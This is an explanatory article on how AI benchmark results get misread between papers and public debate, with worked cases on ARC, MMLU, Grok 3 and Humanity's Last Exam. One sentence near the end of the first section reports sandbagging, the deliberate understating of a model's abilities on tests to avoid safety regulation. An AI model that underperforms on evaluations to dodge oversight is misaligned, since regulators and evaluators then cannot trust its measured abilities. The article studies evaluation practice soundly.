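# How AI benchmark results are misread between the paper and the public debate

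## What a benchmark score depends on and how it reaches the public

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to standardized tests and gives two examples of their influence. In 1987, poor results on the first speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped cause a long shortage of AI funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, set off AI's revival.

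A benchmark score measures how one version of a model did on one version of a test under one set of conditions. Headlines, policy briefs and forecasts usually leave out most of those conditions, and readers then draw conclusions the result does not support. Readers have misread seven well-known results in this way, including a chart whose unit many mistake and scores on tests that share a name.

ClerkTest, a benchmark invented for this example, has 500 office tasks. One task is to work out how much is due on a 240-euro invoice with a 5% discount, and the answer key gives 228 euros. A program sends each task to the model and passes the reply to a grader, which compares it with the key. If Heron, an invented model, gets 375 of the 500 tasks right, it scores 75%. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre,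 names the same parts: a test dataset, which pairs each input with the desired output, and a metric, which sums up the model's success, usually in a single number. When a task has no single right answer, the grader has to do more than compare the reply with a key. Coding benchmarks typically run the model's program against a set of tests, and some benchmarks use a second language model to judge written answers.

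### What goes into the number

Heron's 75% depends on more than Heron. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What the score depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version: the exact release and size | Heron's January release gets 75%, and the March release of the same name gets 81%. |
| Benchmark version and subset: which edition of the test, and which of its tasks | A second edition of ClerkTest drops 20 faulty tasks that Heron had failed, which lifts the score to 78%, while on the 100 tax tasks alone Heron gets 52%. |
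| Harness, or scaffold: the software around the model, which sets its prompts, tools, memory and number of steps | With a calculator and ten steps Heron gets 75%, and with the bare question 60%. |
| Number of attempts | One try at each task gives 75% (the single-attempt score, or pass@1), and 32 tries with the most common answer counting give 82% (the consensus score). |
| Reasoning effort: a setting for how much the model computes before it answers | On "low" Heron writes a few lines of working and gets 68%, and on "high" it writes forty pages and gets 79%. |
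| Grader | Heron answers "228 euros", and a program that accepts only "228" marks it wrong. |
| Who ran the test | Heron's maker reports 78%, and a university that had to guess the prompt reports 73%. |

The harness matters most when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools instead of answering one question. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on a popular coding benchmark by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompts mattered much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One open model scored between 74% and 80% on it under different prompts and settings, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

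A benchmark score also depends on the computing resources available to the agent. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic's engineers varied only these resources and kept the Claude model, the harness and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks the same. The score rose by 6 points from the tightest resource limits to the loosest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks with methods that tight limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages, so the loosest setting was partly an easier test.

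Outside evaluators also depend on whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies cut replies short or returned errors, and its trial counted these as wrong answers. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting was lost between two services, and the same model performed similarly at three effort levels.

Epoch AI found little sign that developers inflate their own models' scores on GPQA Diamond. It compared its own results for one leading model from each of eight developers with the scores those developers had published or endorsed. Six of the developers' scores were higher, but none by more than 2.8 points, and no gap was statistically significant. Epoch AI's results have a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would have missed a small inflation, but it is evidence against a large one on this benchmark.

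### How far chance can move a percentage

ClerkTest's 500 tasks are a sample of the office tasks its makers might have written, and another 500 would have given Heron a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for this. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent tasks right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

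and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 75% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.94 percentage points. The interval is therefore about 3.8 points either way, from 71.2% to 78.8%.

If a rival model gets 76%, it leads by five tasks. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval around the difference is about 5.3 points either way. Comparing the models task by task narrows the interval, because models tend to fail the same tasks, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their results it is still about 3.8 points either way. A one-point lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs roughly 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five, and many well-known benchmarks are much smaller.

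The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading benchmark, the standard error tripled.

A model's answers also differ from one run to the next, and a single run cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from that and how much from the choice of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary by the US standards institute of its 2026 guidance on benchmark statistics, compares two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question fairly consistently on word problems about tables, but more often gave different answers to the same question on logic problems. Differences in hardware or hosting add further variation, which the formula does not cover. For that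 reason, Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agentic benchmarks unless the set-ups are known to match.

Adding more tasks of the same quality does not fix the errors caused by wrong answer keys and faulty graders. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an account of research at the university, describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars". It also reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after corrections to one benchmark.

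Readers seldom get even the simple interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Contamination, saturation, human baselines and construct validity

A precise benchmark score can still mislead. One cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which may let the model recall answers it has already seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers unusually direct evidence. Given one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set with their reference solutions, including a typing error in the original. When the researchers marked every leaked example wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from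 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. Two of the others lost only about 1.5 points. The model might have solved some of the leaked tasks anyway, so the 16.6-point drop is an upper limit on how much the detected leaks raised its average.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to the relevant information in training raises a model's score, using 2,048 new multiple-choice tasks whose answers depended on private information that no model could work out. For each task, one copy of a model received the information in training and another did not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points from a base of about 25%, the level expected from guessing, and the gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. The effect varied so much between models and types of task that no standard deduction could correct a contaminated score.

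A benchmark is saturated when top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on the settings of the team's index. When the team changed them, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but at least half moved to a different category. The paper also distinguishes saturation from two things that people confuse with it. One is stagnation, in which top models score close together but far below the maximum. The other is human-level performance, because a benchmark may still separate models that have reached it. If the test is good, saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task.

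"Human level" depends on the human baseline, the human performance with which a model's score is compared. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that the baseline come from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the model with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Published benchmarks fall far short of this demanding standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports, mostly for models that handle images, and found that only 49 gave a human baseline and only one of those stated a time limit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) adds that researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or colleagues. The same model score can therefore be above or below the human baseline, depending on who took the test.

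The last of these terms, construct validity, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues distinguish the phenomenon, the task and the metric. For the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer. The score measures performance on the word problems, and inferring reasoning ability from it requires a separate argument. Of the 445 papers, 53% offered evidence for such an inference.

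*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models across 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A model could therefore look less biased because it reasons better. This correlation cannot prove that BBQ measures reasoning, partly because "bias" may cover several distinct things. Even so, recent commercial releases often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark.

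### From the paper to the headline

A benchmark score usually first appears in a research paper or a system card, the technical document that a company publishes with a new model. Readers are most likely to find the harness, the number of attempts and the reasoning effort there, though much is still missing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The companies gave many details inconsistently and a few not at all. Example questions and test conditions were among the poorly reported details.

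The company then publishes a launch post with a chart that shows the model's name, the benchmark's name and a percentage. It moves the number of attempts, the effort setting and the harness to a footnote or leaves them out, and usually does the same with the confidence interval. Companies have a commercial interest in how the chart presents the scores because, as Eriksson and colleagues note, they use benchmark scores to market models. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. Where a company and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the companies none.

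Leaderboards and aggregators then gather scores from many places into one table. They tend to leave out who ran each test and which edition or subset they used. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH to one section of MATH-500, which is one of the MATH family of tests. An aggregator can rarely check a score against a second source, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in Reuel and colleagues' collection. When there is a second source, the scores may differ. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which, since evaluators often do not publish their prompts.

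A news story may also omit the model version and turn a result for one model on one test into a claim about "AI". This change often begins in the research paper's abstract. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% state in the full text whether reasoning was switched on, but only 2.2% do so in the abstract. A journalist who reads only the abstract cannot recover the missing details. Gringras and Salahshoor did not count how often newspapers repeat the broader claim.

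A policy brief or forecast may come months or years later, when the date of the test matters a great deal. A brief that cites an old result in the present tense describes a model that its readers may no longer use. A forecaster who joins several scores into a trend line may unknowingly mix harnesses and effort settings. The original paper may not give the test date, since only 18.4% of the full texts in the same audit did.

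These losses can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model looks more reliable than it is when readers mistake a consensus score for the result of a single try, or when the score is contaminated. A strict grader, a poor harness or a faulty connection can make it look weaker. Eriksson and colleagues also describe sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately understates a model's abilities, for instance to avoid safety regulation.

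Testing old or small models also understates what AI can do. In an invented but typical example from Gringras and Salahshoor, a study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and the headline reads "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The median paper in their audit tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. This gap was only a third as large in the papers that stated their test date, so the estimated dates behind the main figure may account for some of it. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study with a newer model, so their audit doesn't show how many of the reported failures a better model would have avoided.

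## Different tests with the same name: ARC

A reader can also lose track of which test produced a score. For example, two well-known but very different AI benchmarks are both called ARC.

The older ARC is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released in 2018. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) describes it as 7,787 science questions, mostly with four answer options, from school exams for pupils aged about 8 to 13. One question asks which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. The answer is luster, but a program that relies on word associations gets it wrong because "mineral" often appears near "hardness" and "mass". The team ran a program of this kind on every question, along with another that searched web text for a sentence stating the answer. The 2,590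 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the rest became the Easy Set. The early neural models they tried did no better than guessing on the Challenge Set, although some simple methods reached 61% on the Easy Set.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the other ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to output only the shape that appears most often. The test-taker has to choose the size of the answer grid and fill in every cell, and an answer with one wrong cell counts as wrong. Chollet left out language and school knowledge so that a model could not succeed by recalling facts.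 The AI2 questions require facts about the world, so a model could do very well on one ARC and very badly on the other.

The 2019 paper called Chollet's test simply ARC. The test was later renamed ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence", a loosely defined term for AI with the full range of human abilities. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark, uses the longer name even for the 2019 test. The word "challenge" is also used for both tests. AI2's harder questions usually appear in results as "ARC-Challenge", while *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) and *NSA* (2025) call Chollet's puzzles the ARC challenge.

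AI testing also had a third ARC. The evaluation group METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. In documents from that year, "ARC Evals" refers to this organisation, not to either benchmark.

### The Llama 3.1 chart

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, with a chart comparing it with rivals. The "ARC Challenge" row showed scores above 90%. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the scores were so high when language models were supposed to do badly on ARC. Another user explained that two tests were called ARC and that Meta had reported results on AI2's.

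The reader had remembered correctly. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores on the grid puzzles stayed around 34% until early 2024. Anyone who mistook Meta's row for a result on those puzzles would have thought models had gone from solving a third of them to nearly all. This reader asked first and got the answer in the same thread, so the episode shows how the mistake arises but not how common it is.

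The user who explained the clash also found it suspicious that the big companies published their scores of 95% or more on AI2's test but left out ARC-AGI. Meta's number was correct, and AI2's test had been in use for six years. But OpenAI made ARC-AGI the centrepiece of a model announcement five months later, when it had a high score to show, which fits the user's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

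The contrast that puzzled the reader has since disappeared for the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition from 2025. Ten of the entries since June 2026 have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that edition is saturated. Smaller systems have caught up quickly too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public contest leaderboard for a system that uses an open model and has no internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) puts the winning score on the contest's private tasks at 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Anyone who still says that language models do badly on ARC is understating what the leading models can do, whichever of these tests they mean.

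AI2's test is now less prominent. The top entry in *Natural Language Understanding on ARC Challenge*, a table by the aggregator Wizwand, is still the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, at 95.3%, which suggests that developers of newer leading models seldom report it. Researchers still use the test for smaller models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes the Challenge questions in several forms, one of them a machine translation into Italian. Epoch AI's *ARC AI2* uses a label that distinguishes the test from Chollet's, but notes that reported results typically combine the Easy and Challenge questions. Readers who know which ARC a score refers to may therefore still need to check which questions it covers.

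### o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The same kind of confusion can arise within the ARC-AGI series, which now has three editions. (The third, from 2026, consists of interactive games.) The best-known case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024, OpenAI presented a preview of o3 that had scored about 75% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87% with far more computing power. The version that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

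It is easy to read these numbers as a collapse from 87% to 3%. The results in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) show that they come from different models on different tests:

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 76% | no score (edition not yet released) |
| o3-preview, high compute | 88% | no score (edition not yet released) |
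| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3, high effort | 82% of the 37 tasks answered, out of 100 | 6% of the 15 tasks answered, out of 120 |

The preview scores are a point higher here than the 75% and 87% in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, probably because of rounding.

The released o3 at medium effort scored 50 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The model and the setting were the same, so this gap shows the effect of the edition alone. The preview's 88% and the released o3's 53% are both scores on ARC-AGI-1, but the released o3 was a different model and had less computing power, which explains the drop. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance, since a score of 53% on 100 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way.

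The score in the high-effort row depends heavily on how missing answers are counted. At this setting, o3 often timed out or returned nothing. On ARC-AGI-1, it answered 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, but if the 63 unanswered tasks count as failures, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often correct, so the 37 tasks were probably easier than average. It kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard and asked people not to report them. At medium effort, only seven answers were missing, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong.

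Someone asked how o3 did on ARC-AGI could truthfully answer 88%, 53% or 3%, and each answer would leave a different impression. The 3%, from ARC-AGI-2, is of little use for comparing o3 with other models of its time. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5% on that test as meaningful, because a model can get that far through incidental pattern matches.

The second edition is much harder partly because it was designed to resist brute-force search through possible rules, which could solve many of the original puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that the entries in the first contest, in 2020, together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by such methods. They made the new tasks more resistant by combining several rules. In one, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. People also need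 longer for the new tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives averages of about 30 seconds per task in the first edition and 5 minutes in the second, though the ARC-AGI-2 paper gives 2.7 minutes for the second.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 needs to be read as carefully as the model scores. Each task in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public, but individual attempts at a test grid succeeded only 66% of the time. A model that scored 80% would be well above that rate and still fail tasks that some ordinary people can solve.

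Websites that collect scores often make the editions harder to tell apart. LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI* ranks models without giving the edition number and puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first with 0.950, which is probably its score on ARC-AGI-1. AI Stats' *ARC AGI 2* lists the same model at 85%.

AI Stats also wrongly lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-pro, two models from early 2025, at 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report 0.9% for both at the same settings. Most likely a person or program mistook 0.9 for a fraction and converted it to a percentage. The error places both models above GPT-5.2 Pro, a much later model with 85.7%.

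### Names that promise a general ability

Even a reader who has the right test and the right edition may infer too much from the test's name. In 2024, *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The article drew on Stanford's annual AI Index, which had found that AI matched or exceeded human scores on benchmarks for abilities such as reading comprehension and image classification. In an essay with the same title, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell objected that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability.

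Mitchell gives four reasons why a model may score well on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure. The first is contamination, meaning that the test questions may have been in the model's training data. The model may also have learned patterns from very similar questions without learning to reason more generally. Third, it may rely on a shortcut. One system for spotting skin cancer in photographs had learned to look for a ruler, because pictures of malignant growths were more likely to include one. Finally, a test score may predict a model's performance in the real world less well than it predicts a person's. We assume that someone who does well on a reading test can also read a contract, but this may not hold for a machine.

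These reasons show that *Nature*'s inference was unsafe, but they do not show that models were worse than people at reading. Mitchell's objection also does not depend on how good the models of 2024 were. A current model may well read better than most people, but a high score on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" would not be enough to show it.

Mitchell calls such names "wishful mnemonics" because they express what the creators hope their test measures. A reasonable reply is that a research field needs goals, and a broad name can state one. ARC Prize makes a similar case for ARC-AGI, arguing that progress towards more human-like AI requires an appropriate feedback signal. If Chollet had called his test "Coloured Grid Puzzles", nobody would have mistaken a high score for general intelligence, but the name would have hidden why he built it.

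The defence works only if readers can tell the goal from the finding, and Chollet's original paper kept the two separate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* suggests that a program with human-level results on the puzzles could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations. It then calls this "highly speculative" and lists among the test's weaknesses that its validity "is not established". To check the test's validity, it proposes measuring how well puzzle scores predict success at other things, first in people and later in AI systems.

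Later descriptions have been less consistent. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a summary of a talk by Chollet, states that a high score does not show that a system is an AGI and that the tests are meant to measure progress towards it. Yet ARC Prize also describes ARC-AGI-1 as an "AGI yardstick", which suggests that a score is an amount of AGI. The Decoder treated the score that way in the headline of an April 2025 article, *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The headline may be partly a joke, and the article explains that the preview and the released model differed. But someone who saw only the headline would think that a test had measured how much general intelligence o3 has, and that the first result was too high. When GPT-6 Astra did very well on the series in September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still warned readers about the name, calling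 the result impressive but no proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task" (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

The name can also make models look worse than they are. If 87% on ARC-AGI-1 seems to mean that AGI is close, then 3% on ARC-AGI-2 seems to mean that it is far away. The low score can reasonably count for more if it reflects the best the model can do, because a system with the full range of human abilities should be able to solve puzzles that ordinary people solve, while a system that solves them may still lack other abilities. But o3 at high effort mostly failed to answer at all. Even a low score that does reflect a model's best performance can soon be out of date. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% to 95.8% in under two years, so anyone who took the 3% as a sign that such puzzles would stay out of reach for long would have been badly wrong.

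## Different prompting in one comparison: Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

Two models' scores on the same edition of a test can be hard to compare if the tester put the questions to each model in a different way. The best-known example dates from December 2023, when Google launched its Gemini models. The largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects such as law, biology and history. Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* quotes Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, calling Gemini the first AI model "to outperform human experts" on the test.

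Google's web page for Gemini Ultra listed MMLU scores of 90.0% for the model, 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, the previous record holder. A footnote said that evaluations of earlier record holders "use different prompting techniques". This was accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the choice of technique decided which model came first.

### Five examples or 32 chains of reasoning

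GPT-4's 86.4% came from few-shot prompting with five examples. Before each test question, the tester shows the model five other questions with their correct answers. The model then picks a letter for the new question once, without writing out any reasoning.

Gemini Ultra's 90.0% came from a procedure that Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), introduces as "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought". It has three steps:

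1. The model answers the same question 32 times and writes out its reasoning each time. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers can differ.
2. The tester counts the final answers and checks whether the most common one has a large enough share.
3. If it does, that answer counts. If it does not, the tester ignores all 32 and takes the answer the model finds most likely without any written reasoning.

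Suppose the required share is 60% (an invented figure). If 24 of the 32 chains end in B, the answer is B. If 13 end in B, 11 in C and 8 in A, no answer reaches 60%, so the model uses the answer it gives without written reasoning, which may be C. The idea is that written reasoning can hurt more than it helps on questions where the chains disagree. Google chose the required share separately for each model, using questions outside the test.

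*Gemini* has results for both models under these two procedures and two intermediate ones:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains, most common answer always counts | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains, most common answer counts only if agreement is high enough | 90.0% | 87.3% |

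OpenAI published the 86.4% score, while Google obtained the 87.3% by running GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid interface in November 2023. GPT-4's two single-answer scores differ by 2.2 points, perhaps because the companies tested different releases of the model.

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when the prompt includes five examples, and Gemini Ultra leads by about the same amount under Google's full procedure. MMLU has roughly 14,000 test questions, so chance would seldom produce a gap of even one point, and both leads are real. The Decoder pointed out at the time that Gemini was ahead under only one of the two main prompting methods. The intermediate rows show that Gemini is still behind after taking 32 samples and moves ahead only with the fallback rule, which adds five points to its score and nothing to GPT-4's.

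Google's page showed a lead of 3.6 points, which shrinks to 2.7 when both models use Google's procedure. If Google had printed its own figure of 87.3% for GPT-4, Gemini would still have come first. Its claim of a lead would then have been defensible for that procedure, though it would not have shown that Gemini knew more law or biology than GPT-4.

Correcting for different prompting can also go too far. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, the Hugging Face user patrickvonplaten compared the models only where the set-ups matched and concluded that Gemini was "not really" better. GPT-4 led on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the models were nearly tied on two other tests. But the comparison left out HumanEval, a coding test on which Gemini Ultra scored 74.4% and GPT-4 scored 67.0%, with no examples in the prompt for either model.

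The comparison on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, was also mismatched. *Gemini* reports a lead of more than five points over the previous best model, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images. But Gemini Ultra's score (62.4%) used its most common answer from 32 tries at each question, while GPT-4V's (56.8%) used a single try. With one try each, Gemini Ultra leads by 2.6 points and wins four of the six disciplines instead of five.

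Press coverage soon left out the prompting conditions. ITPro's *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race* reported that the smaller Gemini Pro scored 79.1% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-3.5's 70%. Google had sampled Gemini Pro eight times per question, while GPT-3.5 had five examples in its prompt and gave one answer per question. With five examples, Gemini Pro scored 71.8%, which cuts its lead from about nine points to less than two.

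### Where the 89.8% for human experts came from

The team that made MMLU, led by Dan Hendrycks, estimated the 89.8% expert score without having a group of experts take the test. Many of the questions come from real exams, and for those the team used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made an educated guess.

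The 89.8% figure represents an imaginary panel with a top candidate for every subject. No single person knows all 57 subjects that well, so even a model scoring just below 89.8% would have broader knowledge than anyone alive. But a model might score just above that and still know less medicine than a good doctor, because a high average can include weak subjects.

Gemini Ultra scored 0.24 points above this estimate of human performance. Even if the human figure were exact, that margin would fall within the 95% confidence interval, which is about half a point either way for a score of 90% on 14,000 questions. The error rate in the answer key is larger still. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 of the questions and found 63 wrong keys,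 or 1.2%. With five examples in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored six points below the human figure.

The announcement was only slightly early. Just over a year later, leading models routinely scored above 90% on MMLU, and anyone still using the 2023 chart to dismiss the idea that a model could perform at expert level on this test would have been out of date.

### Grok 3 and 64 tries

The next widely noticed dispute of this kind came in February 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 and advertised it as the "world's smartest AI". xAI's chart showed results on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the top scores as 93.3 for Grok 3 and 90.8 for the smaller Grok 3 mini. Both were consensus scores over 64 tries, often written cons@64.

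The chart placed them above OpenAI's o3-mini-high (o3-mini at high effort). OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left out that model's own consensus score (Tech Edition, 2025). On first attempts alone, Grok 3 scored below o3-mini-high and slightly below OpenAI's older o1 at medium effort, according to Growthyweb's blog post *Did xAI Mislead People About Grok 3’s Performance?* (2025).

A consensus can raise a score a great deal on a test like AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers tend to scatter. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its tries and gives a different wrong number in most of the others, it scores 40% on that problem with one try and almost always gets it right with 64. But if it makes the same mistake in half of its tries, the consensus will usually be wrong, and the extra tries lower the score. The gain depends on how a model's errors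 are spread, so nobody can work out a rival's consensus score from its single-attempt score.

Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Those charts mostly compared OpenAI's own models with one another, and they don't make xAI's comparison any fairer. xAI could have made a better case with results that didn't depend on consensus scoring. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on the previous year's AIME, on the science test GPQA and on the coding test LiveCodeBench.

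A third party who posts as Teortaxes redrew the chart with consensus scores for nearly every model. Teortaxes thought Grok looked good there and that o3-mini-high's "single" attempt deserved more scrutiny. The second point is fair, because a reasoning model at high effort may try and discard several solutions before it writes down one answer, so "one attempt" is not a fixed amount of work. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom the blog Kowatek cites, said that perhaps the most important figure, the amount of computing and money each score required, was still missing.

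### From 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

Once models had passed 90% on MMLU, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from questions by nearly 1,000 specialists. The paper of the same name (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, got 8.0% right. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two weeks earlier, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam.

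It is tempting to draw a line through these three numbers, but the conditions behind them differ:

| Score | Model | Questions | Tools | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | o1 | Full set | No | The exam's makers |
| 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | Anthropic |
| 68% | Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond | No | Artificial Analysis |

Tools typically let a model search the web and run code while it works on a question. Phan and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer with a simple search, which reduces the advantage of tools but does not eliminate it, since a model can still combine several sources or calculate something it would otherwise have to estimate. Search probably helps most with obscure facts. Without tools, Opus 5.5 got 78% of HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions and 58% of its knowledge questions, so it has more room to improve on knowledge. The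 questions are also public, so a search may find the answers unless the tester blocks the pages that contain them.

Some scores cover only the questions without images. About 14% of the exam requires a diagram or figure, and Phan and colleagues mark the scores of models that took only the text questions. A separate leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), had a top score of 18.57% by April 2025. A model with 50% on the text questions could have anything from 43% to 57% on the full set, depending on its score on the image questions. The full set has also shrunk, from 3,000 questions in an early version to 2,700 in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) and 2,500 in the current edition. Artificial Analysis uses another variant, HLE-MultiChoice, which keeps only text questions with answer options and lets the model decline to answer.

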